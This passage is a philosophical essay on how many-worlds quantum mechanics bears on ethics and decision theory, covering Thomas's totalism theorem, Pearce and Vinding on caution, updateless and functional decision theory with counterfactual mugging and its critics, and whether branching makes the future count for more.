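Thomas's main example is totalism, the view that we should maximise the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. He supposes that 10²⁰ people will live in the future if humanity avoids an early extinction. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a billion adds 10¹¹ lives in expectation, which could be worth ten times the welfare of everybody alive today. Totalists who find this fanatical might say they rank outcomes by total welfare only when the outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, they could be cautious and average the square root of total welfare, or a function of total welfare that has an upper limit.

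Thomas shows that totalists cannot do this if they accept two principles:

- Person-based choice: if every person in one decision has the same prospects as every person in another, treat the two decisions alike.
- Statewise impartiality: if two decisions lead to the same levels of welfare however the uncertainty turns out, and differ only in who is at which level, treat them alike.

Suppose a totalist ranks options by the expected square root of total welfare. If Kate can have 36 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0, the totalist chooses the 36 for her, because √36 = 6 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. Now suppose Ann and Bob can either have 36 each or toss a coin that gives the winner 100 and the loser 0. The total after the toss is always 100, so the totalist compares √100 = 10 with √72 ≈ 8.5 and chooses the toss. But Ann and Bob each have the same prospects as Kate. If the certain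 36 is better for her, it is better for each of them, so it would be strange for a benevolent person to choose the toss.

She could fix the inconsistency by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. The certain 36 is then better for Kate, by 6 to 5, and for Ann and Bob, by 12 to 10. But she would no longer be a totalist. Suppose Alice would get 100 for certain and Bert would get 0 for certain. However the coin lands for Ann and Bob, one of them gets 100 and the other gets 0, just as with Alice and Bert. By statewise impartiality, she must therefore prefer 36 each for Alice and Bert too, even though this lowers the total from 100 to 72. Under Thomas's principles, she may be averse to risk for individuals only if she is equally averse to inequality between them.

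Thomas's theorem is more general. Any theory that satisfies both principles is determined by what it recommends when nothing is uncertain, and also by what it recommends when only one person is involved. To turn an uncertain decision into a certain one, Thomas imagines that each possible result happens in its own branch, with its own copies of the people. If heads is twice as likely as tails, he includes two copies of the heads branch. The theory must recommend the same choice under uncertainty as it does for this larger population.

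Thomas calls the multiverse a metaphor here, and the theorem does not assume many-worlds. But the theorem is still a good reply to Price, who holds that a gamble becomes a question of distribution once all its outcomes are real. If Thomas's principles are right, we should already treat every gamble as a question of distribution, and discovering that the branches exist would not change the answer.

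If 60 and 100 measure total welfare, a totalist would say the government should take the gamble. Even the person who adds up the square roots of each individual's welfare might have to agree. Suppose the future worth 100 is better only because more people live in it, each as well off as the people in the future worth 60. Each life then adds the same amount to her sum, so the sum is proportional to the number of people, and the gamble is again better, by 70 to 60. (This ignores the harm to people who are alive when the catastrophe happens.) She has a reason for caution only to the extent that the gamble makes some lives worse to make others better.

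People who believe in fair lotteries will reject statewise impartiality, because under that principle it is irrelevant that Bob had a chance of getting 100 and Bert never did. Thomas deliberately sets such considerations aside, because he is asking only what follows from concern for each person's good. Papineau and Rowe agree with him that Bob's chance is worth nothing in a single world, but they think it is worth something when another Bob really wins.

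Thomas also admits that the principles fail for infinite populations. Suppose that infinitely many people are at level 10 and infinitely many are at −1. We can group them so that there are a thousand happy people for each unhappy one, or equally correctly, a thousand unhappy people for each happy one. The first grouping corresponds to a gamble that will almost certainly give Kate 10, and the second to one that will almost certainly give her −1. The principles would require the same verdict on both gambles, which he considers a terrible result. He could limit the principles to finite populations, but he finds that unsatisfactory without an account of what to do in the infinite case.

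### Extreme caution

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that many-worlds should make us far more careful in everyday life. Magnus Vinding's *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* quotes him as saying that people should drive "ultracautiously" to minimise the number of branches in which they injure anyone. Pearce says they can't reduce that number to zero, because quantum mechanics would be false if a motorist injured no one in any branch.

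Like Pearce, Vinding wants to reduce suffering, but he thinks Pearce has chosen the wrong target. He thinks we should try to minimise suffering over all the branches, whoever causes it, and that great caution can increase suffering by making us less effective. For example, an ambulance driver who drives very slowly might reduce the weight of the branches where she hits someone from 0.0002 to 0.0001. If the delay also raises the weight of the branches where her patient dies from 0.05 to 0.06, she has done much more harm than good.

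The same applies to the government's safe course, which looked attractive partly because it carried no risk. Suppose slow development leaves the country exposed to some other disaster, which reduces the value to 0 in branches with a total weight of 0.2. The safe course then has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 = 48. Its score under the square-root rule falls to about 6.2, so the gamble scores higher even under that rule.

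Vinding's second reply is that a small probability of a very bad outcome is as worth avoiding in one world as in many. This assumes expected-value reasoning, so it would not persuade Price, but it is a fair answer to Pearce. Someone who wants to reduce the number of branches in which they injure people already accepts that the amount of harm matters. Since there is no exact number of branches, the best reading of "fewer" branches is "less weight". A driver in a single world has the same reason to reduce her probability of hitting someone.

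Vinding also points out that the argument for caution does not depend on quantum mechanics. In a large enough universe, every accident with even a slight probability happens to someone very like you. People who already believe in such a universe and drive normally should not change their habits when they learn about branches. One could instead conclude that they should have been driving more slowly all along. Vinding concedes that his own conclusion may be biased by his strong desire to preserve common sense.

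Pearce could still follow Wallace and say that we have underestimated how bad the worst outcomes are. In the government's original choice, the gamble is worse than the safe course if extinction scores below about −33 instead of 0. At −50, for example, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55. But a catastrophe in one branch is no worse for its victims than the same catastrophe in a single world, so if −50 is the right score, it is right whether or not many-worlds is true.

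### Long shots

Suppose a donor can fund research with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If there is only one world, she will almost certainly waste her money. If many-worlds is true and the chance is quantum, the research is certain to prevent the catastrophe in branches with 0.001 of the total weight. The expected value is the same in both cases, but a donor who dislikes long shots because she wants to be sure of achieving something may find this one more appealing under many-worlds.

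She should check that the chance is quantum, because a method of controlling AI probably works in every branch or in none. Suppose her credence that the method works is 0.02, and developers would adopt a working method in time in branches with 0.05 of the total weight. The expected gain is still 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the weight, but she should be 98% confident that her money will achieve nothing in any branch, so many-worlds gives her very little of the assurance she wanted.

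One could also draw the opposite lesson, and prefer projects that do some good in as many branches as possible. For example, if the government has already taken its gamble, the future is worth 100 in branches with 0.7 of the weight and 0 in the rest. The donor can then choose between two projects. One would raise the value of every good branch from 100 to 100.2. The other would move 0.001 of the weight from extinction to a good future.

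| Project | Weight of branches it helps | Gain in expected value | Gain in expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better good futures | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | about 0.007 |
| Long shot against extinction | 0.001 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.10 | 0.001 × 10 = 0.010 |

Expected value favours the project that helps in more branches. The square-root rule, under which the government avoids the gamble, favours the long shot because it gives priority to the branches where things go worst. A donor who believed in only one world would calculate the same four gains using these rules.

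## Choosing one policy for all branches

The donor knew the government had already gambled when she chose between her projects, so she left the safe course out of her calculation. People nearly always decide this way, dropping the possibilities they have learned are false and doing the best they can with the rest. In 2009, two contributors to the online forum LessWrong questioned whether this is always right. Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle about it, and Wei Dai proposed that an agent should choose a policy, a rule that fixes what it does for each thing it might observe. The agent should pick the policy that does best over all the branches together, and keep to it even in a branch where it turns out badly.

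### Omega's coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You had never heard of this game before today, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

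Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game, you would gladly have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But you signed nothing, and paying now will only make you $100 poorer.

Both main schools of decision theory recommend refusing. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and handing over $100 does not cause you to receive a prize. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what you should expect if you learn you have taken them. Since you already know that the coin landed tails, paying is no evidence that you will get a prize either. Yet followers of both theories would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this inconsistency as a safety problem for advanced AI, because a system that expects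 to break its own plans has a motive to modify itself, which is risky.

### The value of a policy

Dai's theory later became known as updateless decision theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) considers an AI that knows its own program and must choose what the program returns for each input. The program runs in the AI when Omega asks for the money, and Omega may also run a copy of it to make the prediction. So what the program returns for "tails" also affects what happens on heads.

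McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure in two steps. The agent first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at any input, and selects the best mapping. When an input arrives, it returns whatever that mapping assigns to it, and needs no further calculation. Applied to branches, the quantity to maximise is

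value of a policy = *w*₁ × *v*₁(policy) + *w*₂ × *v*₂(policy) + …

where each *w* is again a branch's weight, and each *v* is now the value of what happens there if the agent follows the policy everywhere.

An ordinary agent who sees tails sets the weight of heads to 0 and the weight of tails to 1, while Dai's agent leaves both at 0.5. Dai's agent still responds to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe different actions for heads and tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues that agreeing to pay wins more overall because the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight.

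### When policies and updating agree

In most decisions, the two methods give the same answer. Suppose that what happens in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. Then *v*₁ depends only on the part of the policy that applies to branch 1, *v*₂ only on the part that applies to branch 2, and so on, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Because *w*₁ is a fixed positive number, the action that maximises *w*₁ × *v*₁ also maximises *v*₁. An agent who has learned that she is in branch 1 and ignores the other branches would also maximise *v*₁.

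When an agent can't tell two branches apart, the policy must prescribe the same action in both. The relevant part of the sum is then *w*₁ × *v*₁ + *w*₂ × *v*₂. Updating divides both weights by *w*₁ + *w*₂ so that they add up to 1. This doesn't change which action is best.

Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. An AI draws the balls one at a time and states a probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Nobody programs it to update its beliefs; it just looks for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Half of those orders begin with red, and red comes second in 4/9 of that half. If the policy says *p* after a first red ball, that prediction contributes

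½ × [4/9 × log *p* + 5/9 × log(1 − *p*)]

to the average. The best value of *p* is 4/9, the proportion of red balls among the nine that remain, and the ½ makes no difference. The AI ends up with the same predictions as a statistician who updates after every draw.

The same cancellation occurs when people receive bad news about AI. Suppose that the outlook is poor in branches with 0.4 of the total weight, and some people learn that they are in one of these branches. Their chance of survival is 2%, and a great effort would raise it to 4%. Survival is worth 100, and making the effort subtracts 1 whether or not it succeeds.

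| | Value in the grim branches | Contribution to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Effort | 0.04 × 100 − 1 = 3 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The other branches, which have 0.6 of the weight, add the same amount whether or not people in the grim branches make the effort. The effort gains 1 if we count only the grim branches and 0.4 if we count all of them, so it is worth making either way. With a downside greater than 2, people should give up under both counts. The policy view therefore doesn't justify giving up on a grim branch just because other branches are luckier.

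The methods come apart when the outcome in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as in Omega's game. This can happen without a perfect predictor. Imagine that a regulator will let a company build an AI system only if she is convinced that the company would shut it down after a failed safety test. She is a good judge of this. The test will fail in 0.4 of the weight. If it goes well, the system is worth 50 to the company. If it fails, shutting down costs the company 20, and carrying on costs it nothing. A company with a policy of shutting down gets permission, which is worth

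0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−20) = 22

to it. A company that would carry on never gets permission and ends up with 0. But once the test has failed, carrying on is better for the company by 20, and a company that always reconsiders will carry on. The regulator can foresee this, so she turns that company away at the start.

The other exception arises when value doesn't add up across branches. Dai points out that a probability for each world and a value for each outcome are enough to make a decision only if a person's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others. Someone who wants different civilisations in different branches can't decide what to do in her own branch without considering what the others contain.

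### Why pay after losing?

Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a benefit that never arrives could count as winning. One participant in the discussion answered by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." You would then wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked.

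Another participant offered a more familiar story. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your house with the last two, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would agree that they owe Bob $100, although the money now buys them nothing. The comparison is imperfect because you will want Bob's help again, and because Bob's purchase didn't depend on his predicting that you would pay him back.

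The case for paying is clearer in a symmetrical version of Omega's game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always come out $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse get nothing. But this doesn't show that you should pay in the original game. If you know that you would act the same way on heads as on tails, paying in the symmetrical game is evidence that you will get the prize in your own branch, whereas in the original game the branch where you are asked to pay has no prize.

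Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a close relative of Dai's theory called functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises this theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines that a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz finds this insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because the threat has already arrived.

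Schwarz also disputes the claim that people who refuse to pay blackmailers do better, because among people who face a threat, those who pay do far better. Refusers may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, but that depends on their surroundings, and somebody could set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. A participant in the discussion of *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replied that critics find these failures only in cases that have practically no chance of happening. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its point from neutral premises. If he were designing an agent, he would make it rank actions by their effects and care what happens to others. He adds that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission could rationally defy a blackmailer without any new theory.

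The philosopher William MacAskill takes the objection further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, you choose between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take the left one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

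On the policy view, the prediction that matters is what you would do on seeing a bomb. Taking the left box anyway saves $100 in almost every case and kills you in one case in 10²⁴, so it is the better policy unless you consider your death more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. MacAskill thinks any sensible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you know for certain what each action will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result. Here that means paying the $100 and living.

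Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that the description of the case already implies that other outcomes were possible. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how people come to face it, and should then judge those people by how they do over that whole process. By that standard, people who would take the left box do very well, except for an extremely small fraction who are unlucky.

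The two principles contradict each other, and the example doesn't settle which is right. Intuitions about a probability of 10⁻²⁴ are hard to trust, and a real person who saw the bomb should conclude that she was wrong about the predictor. Still, the example shows what someone may have to do under the policy view. Participants in the original discussion raised the stakes in a similar way. In their version, Omega would have revealed how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so Omega wants you to murder 15 people. One reply was that anyone in this position is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

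MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. He could say that it is best to be a person who pays Omega, but that paying is still irrational. This distinction explains much of the policy view's appeal, and many people think about promises this way. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes a similar separation but keeps the policy view's practical advice. It suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to in advance. One then keeps the commitment out of loyalty to one's past self, without having to call the resulting act rational. In the paper's version of the bomb case, a person who has made this commitment nearly gives in but takes the left box.

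Schwarz's more technical objection to functional decision theory is that the agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it really returns. That is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours would omit it and omits it wherever ours would print it. Whether the two calculators do the same sum depends on what the sign means in that country. Dai's formulation faces similar problems when the agent has to work out where else its program runs. They matter less in Omega's game, which stipulates that Omega predicts correctly.

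### A quantum coin and a digit of pi

If the coin is quantum and many-worlds is true, a person who follows a policy of paying has two successors of equal weight, one who has gained $10,000 and one who has lost $100. Nesov's claim that nothing else in reality will change if you pay is false in this case.

The unlucky woman could still object that the winner isn't her successor. Greaves's caring measure covers how a person should divide her concern among people who will continue her life, and after the toss, the woman in the heads branch does not continue the life of the woman in the tails branch. So a purely self-interested person might endorse the policy before the toss and abandon it afterward. Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when her later selves in every branch agree.

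An impartial person, by contrast, values the $10,000 equally whether she or someone else receives it. When she sees tails, she learns which branch she is in, but she already knew that both branches existed, and the winner in the other branch matters to her as much as before. If she also accepts that her decision and Omega's prediction are correlated, even though neither causes the other, she has a reason to pay that doesn't depend on loyalty to a past self. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) lists this as one of four reasons for following a policy like Dai's. The reasons are easy to confuse because all four support paying in the simplest case.

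Nesov's postscript separates them. He asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands the same way in nearly all branches by weight. Suppose you didn't know which way that was and gave each side a credence of 0.5. You then learn that it lands tails in all but a millionth of the weight. Judged by your earlier credence, the policy of paying is still worth $4,950. Judged by the weights, it is worth

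0.000001 × $10,000 − 0.999999 × $100 ≈ −$99.99

Someone who pays out of concern for people in real branches should now refuse, because there are hardly any winners, but someone who pays to be consistent with her earlier point of view should still pay.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) describes a version of the problem in which no branch wins anything. Omega asks you for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid had it been even. Before anyone looks up the digit, it once again seems that the policy of paying is worth $4,950, even though the digit is even in every branch.

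It is also unclear what Omega is predicting. The next digit of pi is 5, so if the game uses that digit, Omega must work out what you would have done if it had been even. Nesov suggests that Omega finds the part of your decision program that calculates the digit, replaces its answer with "even" and runs the result. A commenter objected that there is no objective fact about what you would do if a digit of pi were different, so the answer depends on how Omega edits the program. There is a fact about what you would do if somebody *told* you the digit was even, but a participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) noted that anyone who checked the digit would discover the lie.

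The 2012 post nevertheless gives an argument for paying. An AI with too little computing power to calculate the millionth digit of pi is writing a more powerful program and must decide in advance whether that program should pay Omega. For the first AI, this amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It should accept, so it should write a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to that program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that such a program should inherit a "logical prior" from its less capable creators. The program would pay Omega because of that prior, but if offered a straightforward bet on the digit, it would calculate the digit first.

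The argument explains why the first AI would want to build a program that pays, but it is less clear why anyone else should pay. *Disentangling four motivations* asks why a person should care about logically impossible worlds, and its best suggestion is that there may be a real world elsewhere in which Omega bet on the opposite parity. Without such a world, nobody ever gets the $10,000. Likewise, if it is a mathematical fact that making AI safe is harder than people had hoped, there is no other branch where it is easy.

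### Whose weights?

Dai's theory needs weights from before any observation. Physics supplies them for a quantum coin, but an agent that has observed nothing knows no physics. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
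- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each of them.

Each reading involves an arbitrary choice of weights. Dai leans towards the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. That reading resembles Greaves's caring measure, but it covers every possible world, including those with other laws of physics, where the Born rule can't guide the choice of weights.

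A commenter asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Another participant answered that we don't choose our values for convenience. If you wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets after seeing proof that all possible worlds are real, you already care more about orderly worlds than about worlds arranged to please you. The same answer applies to someone who decides to care only about branches where AI turns out to be harmless. She would have no reason to make AI safe, but hardly anyone concerned about the future has values like that.

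The choice of weights has practical consequences even in Omega's game. A participant in the original discussion invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *p*, paying is the better policy only if

(1 − *p*) × $4,950 > *p* × $10,000

which means that *p* must be less than about 0.33. Nesov's defenders reply that you should use the weights you would have had if you knew the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. By then Omega has appeared and No-mega has not, so *p* is tiny. This is a reasonable answer, but no one was ever in that state of knowledge, because Omega explained the rules only after the coin had landed. The agent has to decide which of the things it has learned to set aside.

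MacAskill argues that setting evidence aside leads to absurd results in everyday life. Suppose you used to think you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. He says that if you maximise expected utility by your earlier beliefs, you will order avocado. Demski replies that this confuses a policy with an action. Suppose your earlier credence in preferring avocado was 0.8, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 and the other 4. Always ordering avocado had an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, while ordering whichever you turned out to prefer had an expected value of 10. So by your earlier beliefs, the best policy was to order hummus if you found that you preferred it. Demski is right, for the same reason that Dai's AI learns from the balls it draws.

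A person can avoid choosing weights from before all experience by starting from her current beliefs. If she commits today to the policy that looks best today, she will pay Omega for coins tossed tomorrow, but she has no such reason to pay for coins that landed before she committed. This is probably the easiest version for most people to accept. It is also the version that takes account of bad news they already have, so if they know that their branch is grim, they choose a policy for the futures of a grim branch.

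### Action and regret

A policy that was best overall can still turn out badly, and people can regret the outcome without thinking they chose wrongly. In a standard example, you are dying in a desert, and a driver who predicts people well will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 in town. The narrator of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* reaches the cash machine and badly wants to keep the money, but he pays anyway and is glad he was the kind of person the driver would rescue. Dai's theory ranks policies by their value and doesn't require him to enjoy paying, so his reluctance isn't evidence against the policy.

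The policy view does have one odd implication for how to take bad news. Go back to the people in the grim branch, and suppose that the hopeful branches are worth 90. If those in the grim branches make the effort, the whole is worth

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 3 = 55.2

People who knew the weights could calculate the total over all branches before learning that they were in a grim one. The news doesn't change that total, so a person who cared only about it would have no reason to be disappointed.

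Few people care only about the total, and the theory doesn't require them to. They can grieve for their children and for everyone else who will probably die with them, and still make the effort because it is worth making. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than anyone had thought in the hopeful branches too should disappoint even someone who cares only about the total, because it would mean that the figure of 55.2 was too high.

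## Whether a larger reality makes one future count for more or less

The total of 55.2 assumes that the branches have a combined weight of 1 however often they split. Counting people instead would give a total that grows every day, because each split adds more people. A LessWrong post, *Ethics in Many Worlds*, argues that this might make the future matter vastly more than the present. But others conclude that one future matters less if there are plenty of good ones elsewhere.

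### Ten times as many people every day

In the post's simplified model, each world splits into ten every 24 hours. Suppose you can give your partner five hours of spa treatment today or two hours in ten days, at the same price and with no lasting effects either way. In ten days there will be 10¹⁰ (ten billion) copies of your partner, so the later treatment produces 20 billion hours of pleasure and the earlier one produces five. For the same reason, an hour of dental work today is much better than half an hour in ten days, which would add up to five billion hours of discomfort.

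The author means this as a claim about what is morally best, since self-interest would depend on which of the copies are you. Average utilitarians, who want to raise average welfare, can ignore it because multiplying everyone by ten leaves the average unchanged.

Doubts about many-worlds hardly weaken the argument. If *q* is your credence that branching multiplies people in this way, the later treatment has an expected value of

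2 × [(1 − *q*) + *q* × 10¹⁰] hours

which exceeds five hours once *q* is greater than about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in seven billion. The author compares this to Pascal's wager. (The sum also assumes that an hour in one of many branches is worth as much as an hour in the only world there is.)

Real branching would be far faster than in the model. Vinding discusses the physicist Bryce DeWitt's remark about 10¹⁰⁰ slightly imperfect copies of oneself, all constantly splitting. If the number of sentient beings grew by that factor every second, the last second of sentient life would outweigh everything before it. People deciding what to do about AI could then disregard the welfare of nearly everyone who will ever live, except where it affected that last second.

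### Weight as a way of counting

The usual answer is that a split divides weight without adding any. Each of the ten new branches has a tenth of the old branch's weight, so the later treatment is worth

10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 2 = 2 hours

and you should book today.

A philosopher of physics told the author that the argument probably depends on counting branches, which have no exact number. The author replies that people don't have exact boundaries either, and that there could be more minds tomorrow even if nobody can say precisely how many. But different ways of counting branches don't give even roughly the same number, as sensible ways of counting a crowd would, so it is unclear what "ten times as many" would mean.

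The author's better rejoinder starts from Vaidman's point that nobody feels the weight of her branch. If an experience matters because of what it is like, a low-weight life seems to matter no less, since it feels no fainter to the person living it. A person's branch today also has only a tiny fraction of the weight of the branch she was in yesterday, yet her happiness does not seem to matter many orders of magnitude less than it did then.

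One commenter answered that weight is a generalisation of counting, not a property of the experience. A headache doesn't hurt more because a million other people have one too, yet a million headaches are worse than one. Utilitarians already multiply what an experience is like by the number of people who have it, and the commenter proposes multiplying by weight instead. On this view, a woman's happiness today does in one sense count for less than it did yesterday, because she is now one of a great many successors who together count for as much as she did yesterday.

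The same commenter argued that we need weights to predict anything, including our own future experiences, and that it would be strange to use them for ourselves but a different measure for everyone else. This answers the complaint that weight is a mysterious dimming of people's lives, though it doesn't prove that weight matters morally.

The author also imagines a conscious computer built from wires and relays. Splitting every part in two and separating the halves leaves two thinner machines running the same program, and ten rounds of this produce 1,024 machines. It seems absurd that the first machine already contained 1,024 minds, so the splitting must have created new ones. A believer in weight can agree, because the machines end up as separate objects in one branch and each has the whole weight of that branch. The same was true of Bob's copies when he split in two to share an inheritance.

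Another possibility is that the people in the new branches existed before the split. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (Ridley 2025) mentions versions of many-worlds, including one by Simon Saunders, that treat the quantum state as a collection of whole histories extended through time. Vinding similarly suggests picturing an unravelling rope instead of a growing tree. He quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who says that the number of distinguishable universes is vast but finite and does not grow exponentially, and that observers merely move from one to another. If that is right, a split only separates people who were alike until then.

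*Ethics in Many Worlds* leaves open whether the number of minds increases when worlds split. A dozen transparent sheets printed with the same picture look like a single picture when stacked. If a mind is a pattern, worlds that overlap perfectly may likewise contain only one mind, and the number of minds would increase when those worlds diverged. The answer based on branch weight is safer because it doesn't depend on how many minds there were before the split.

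The form of branch counting that Saunders defended in 2021 supports comparisons between outcomes, but it doesn't help the spa argument because it gives no reason to think that there is more of everything later. He divides the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude and compares how many of them contain each outcome. If "up" has a weight of 0.7 and we use 1,000 equal branches, 700 of them contain "up", so the ratios agree with the Born rule. Only the ratios are definite, since we could just as well use a million branches, 700,000 of them with "up". If we use branches of the same weight today and in ten days, we will find equally many on both days, because the total weight is the same.

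### The youngest universes

Eternal inflation has led some people to conclude that the *nearest* moment matters most. In this theory, new universes form at an exponentially growing rate. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum uses a figure connected with the physicist Alan Guth, in which the number of universes grows by a factor of 10 to the power of 10³⁴ every second. By that figure, for each universe of a given age, there are always that many universes one second younger.

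Suppose an act does a little good within a second and much more a century later. At any one time, the universes where someone like you has just acted vastly outnumber those where a century has passed since. So nearly all the good that exists at that time is the small, immediate kind. You can't influence the other universes, but according to evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence of what similar people choose there. The contributor concludes that perhaps everyone should try to maximise value in the next moment, and presents the idea as a curiosity that might have serious consequences.

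A commenter showed that the conclusion depends on the order of addition. In his example, each universe lasts two steps, and one universe begins at step 0, ten at step 1, a hundred at step 2, and so on.

| | Value in a universe's first step | Value in its second step | Total per universe | Running total after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient policy | 1 | 5 | 6 | 166 |
| Hasty policy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 344 |

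If we add up everything that has happened so far, the hasty policy comes out about twice as good as the patient one, however long we wait. Yet every universe that completes its history does better under the patient policy. This is because the running total always includes a huge number of new universes that have not yet reached their second step.

If each universe in the example contained one person who lived through both steps, every person would be better off in a patient universe, so the patient policy seems more sensible. Vinding adds that inflation starts new universes from scratch rather than copying the Earth as it is now, so it gives us no extra descendants.

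Someone who thinks that even a tiny credence in many-worlds should make us favour the distant future must also consider a tiny credence that we should favour the next second. The two arguments recommend opposite policies, and each gets its enormous numbers from a questionable way of adding up.

### Good futures elsewhere

People often care less about an additional good thing when they already have many. If the same is true of civilisations, good futures in other branches or distant regions could make ours matter less.

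Suppose a woman values flourishing civilisations by the square root of their number. If ours is the only one that could flourish, saving it raises her score from 0 to 1. If 9,999 others are flourishing elsewhere, saving ours raises the score from 99.995 to 100, a gain of only 0.005. In the second case she might give up much less of her own comfort for our future, provided that her comfort is not counted under the same square root.

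But this doesn't affect her choice between two ways of helping. If one project would do twice as much good here as another, she still values it almost exactly twice as much, because the civilisations elsewhere shrink both gains by the same factor.

Her attitude to risk does change. Recall the government that can have a future worth 60 for certain, or gamble on one worth 100 with a probability of 0.7. Here the 0.7 is a credence about whether the technology is safe. If nothing else exists, the square root favours the safe course, by 7.75 to 7. Now add 10,000 units of value elsewhere, which exist whatever the government does:

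safe course: √10,060 ≈ 100.30

gamble: 0.7 × √10,100 + 0.3 × √10,000 ≈ 100.35

She now prefers the gamble. With so much value secure elsewhere, her square-root function is nearly a straight line over the range that the government can affect, so she is almost neutral about risk. This happens only if she applies the square root to the total value in all of reality. If she applies it to each branch separately and then averages by weight, the value in other branches doesn't affect her choice.

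Another reason to care less is that a second copy of something may add no value. In a LessWrong discussion of this question, one participant imagined giving an uploaded person a perfect experience, then filling the universe with computers that run the same program over and over. He felt this would be no better than running it once. If he is right, and someone elsewhere is already living almost exactly the life you could make possible here, then making it possible may add no value either.

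He was less sure about pigs on a factory farm. Their lives are much alike, but each pig wants its own suffering to stop and gets no comfort from another pig having already suffered the same way. Another participant pointed out that if duplicates were worthless, many-worlds would make quantum suicide harmless, because the survivor would have everything of value in the person who died. Even people who are sure of many-worlds rarely accept that quantum suicide is harmless.

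It is also hard to say what counts as a duplicate. A long series of experiences could lead from a quiet breakfast to a battle, each differing imperceptibly from the last, and no point in the series looks like the place where value should suddenly jump. The second participant preferred to discount experiences gradually by how similar they are to others. But in a reality that contained every possible life, almost nothing anyone did would matter under this rule, and preventing a painful life would be as pointless as creating a happy one. Someone who values variety for its own sake can accept that such a reality already has all possible variety and still care about the people living in it.

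### Wei Dai on a universe that is too small

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to "astronomical waste", the good lives lost while the universe's resources go unused. He cites a speculative estimate that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our supercluster of galaxies alone. Wei Dai asked whether even this might be too little to care about, in an argument he later recalled in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018).

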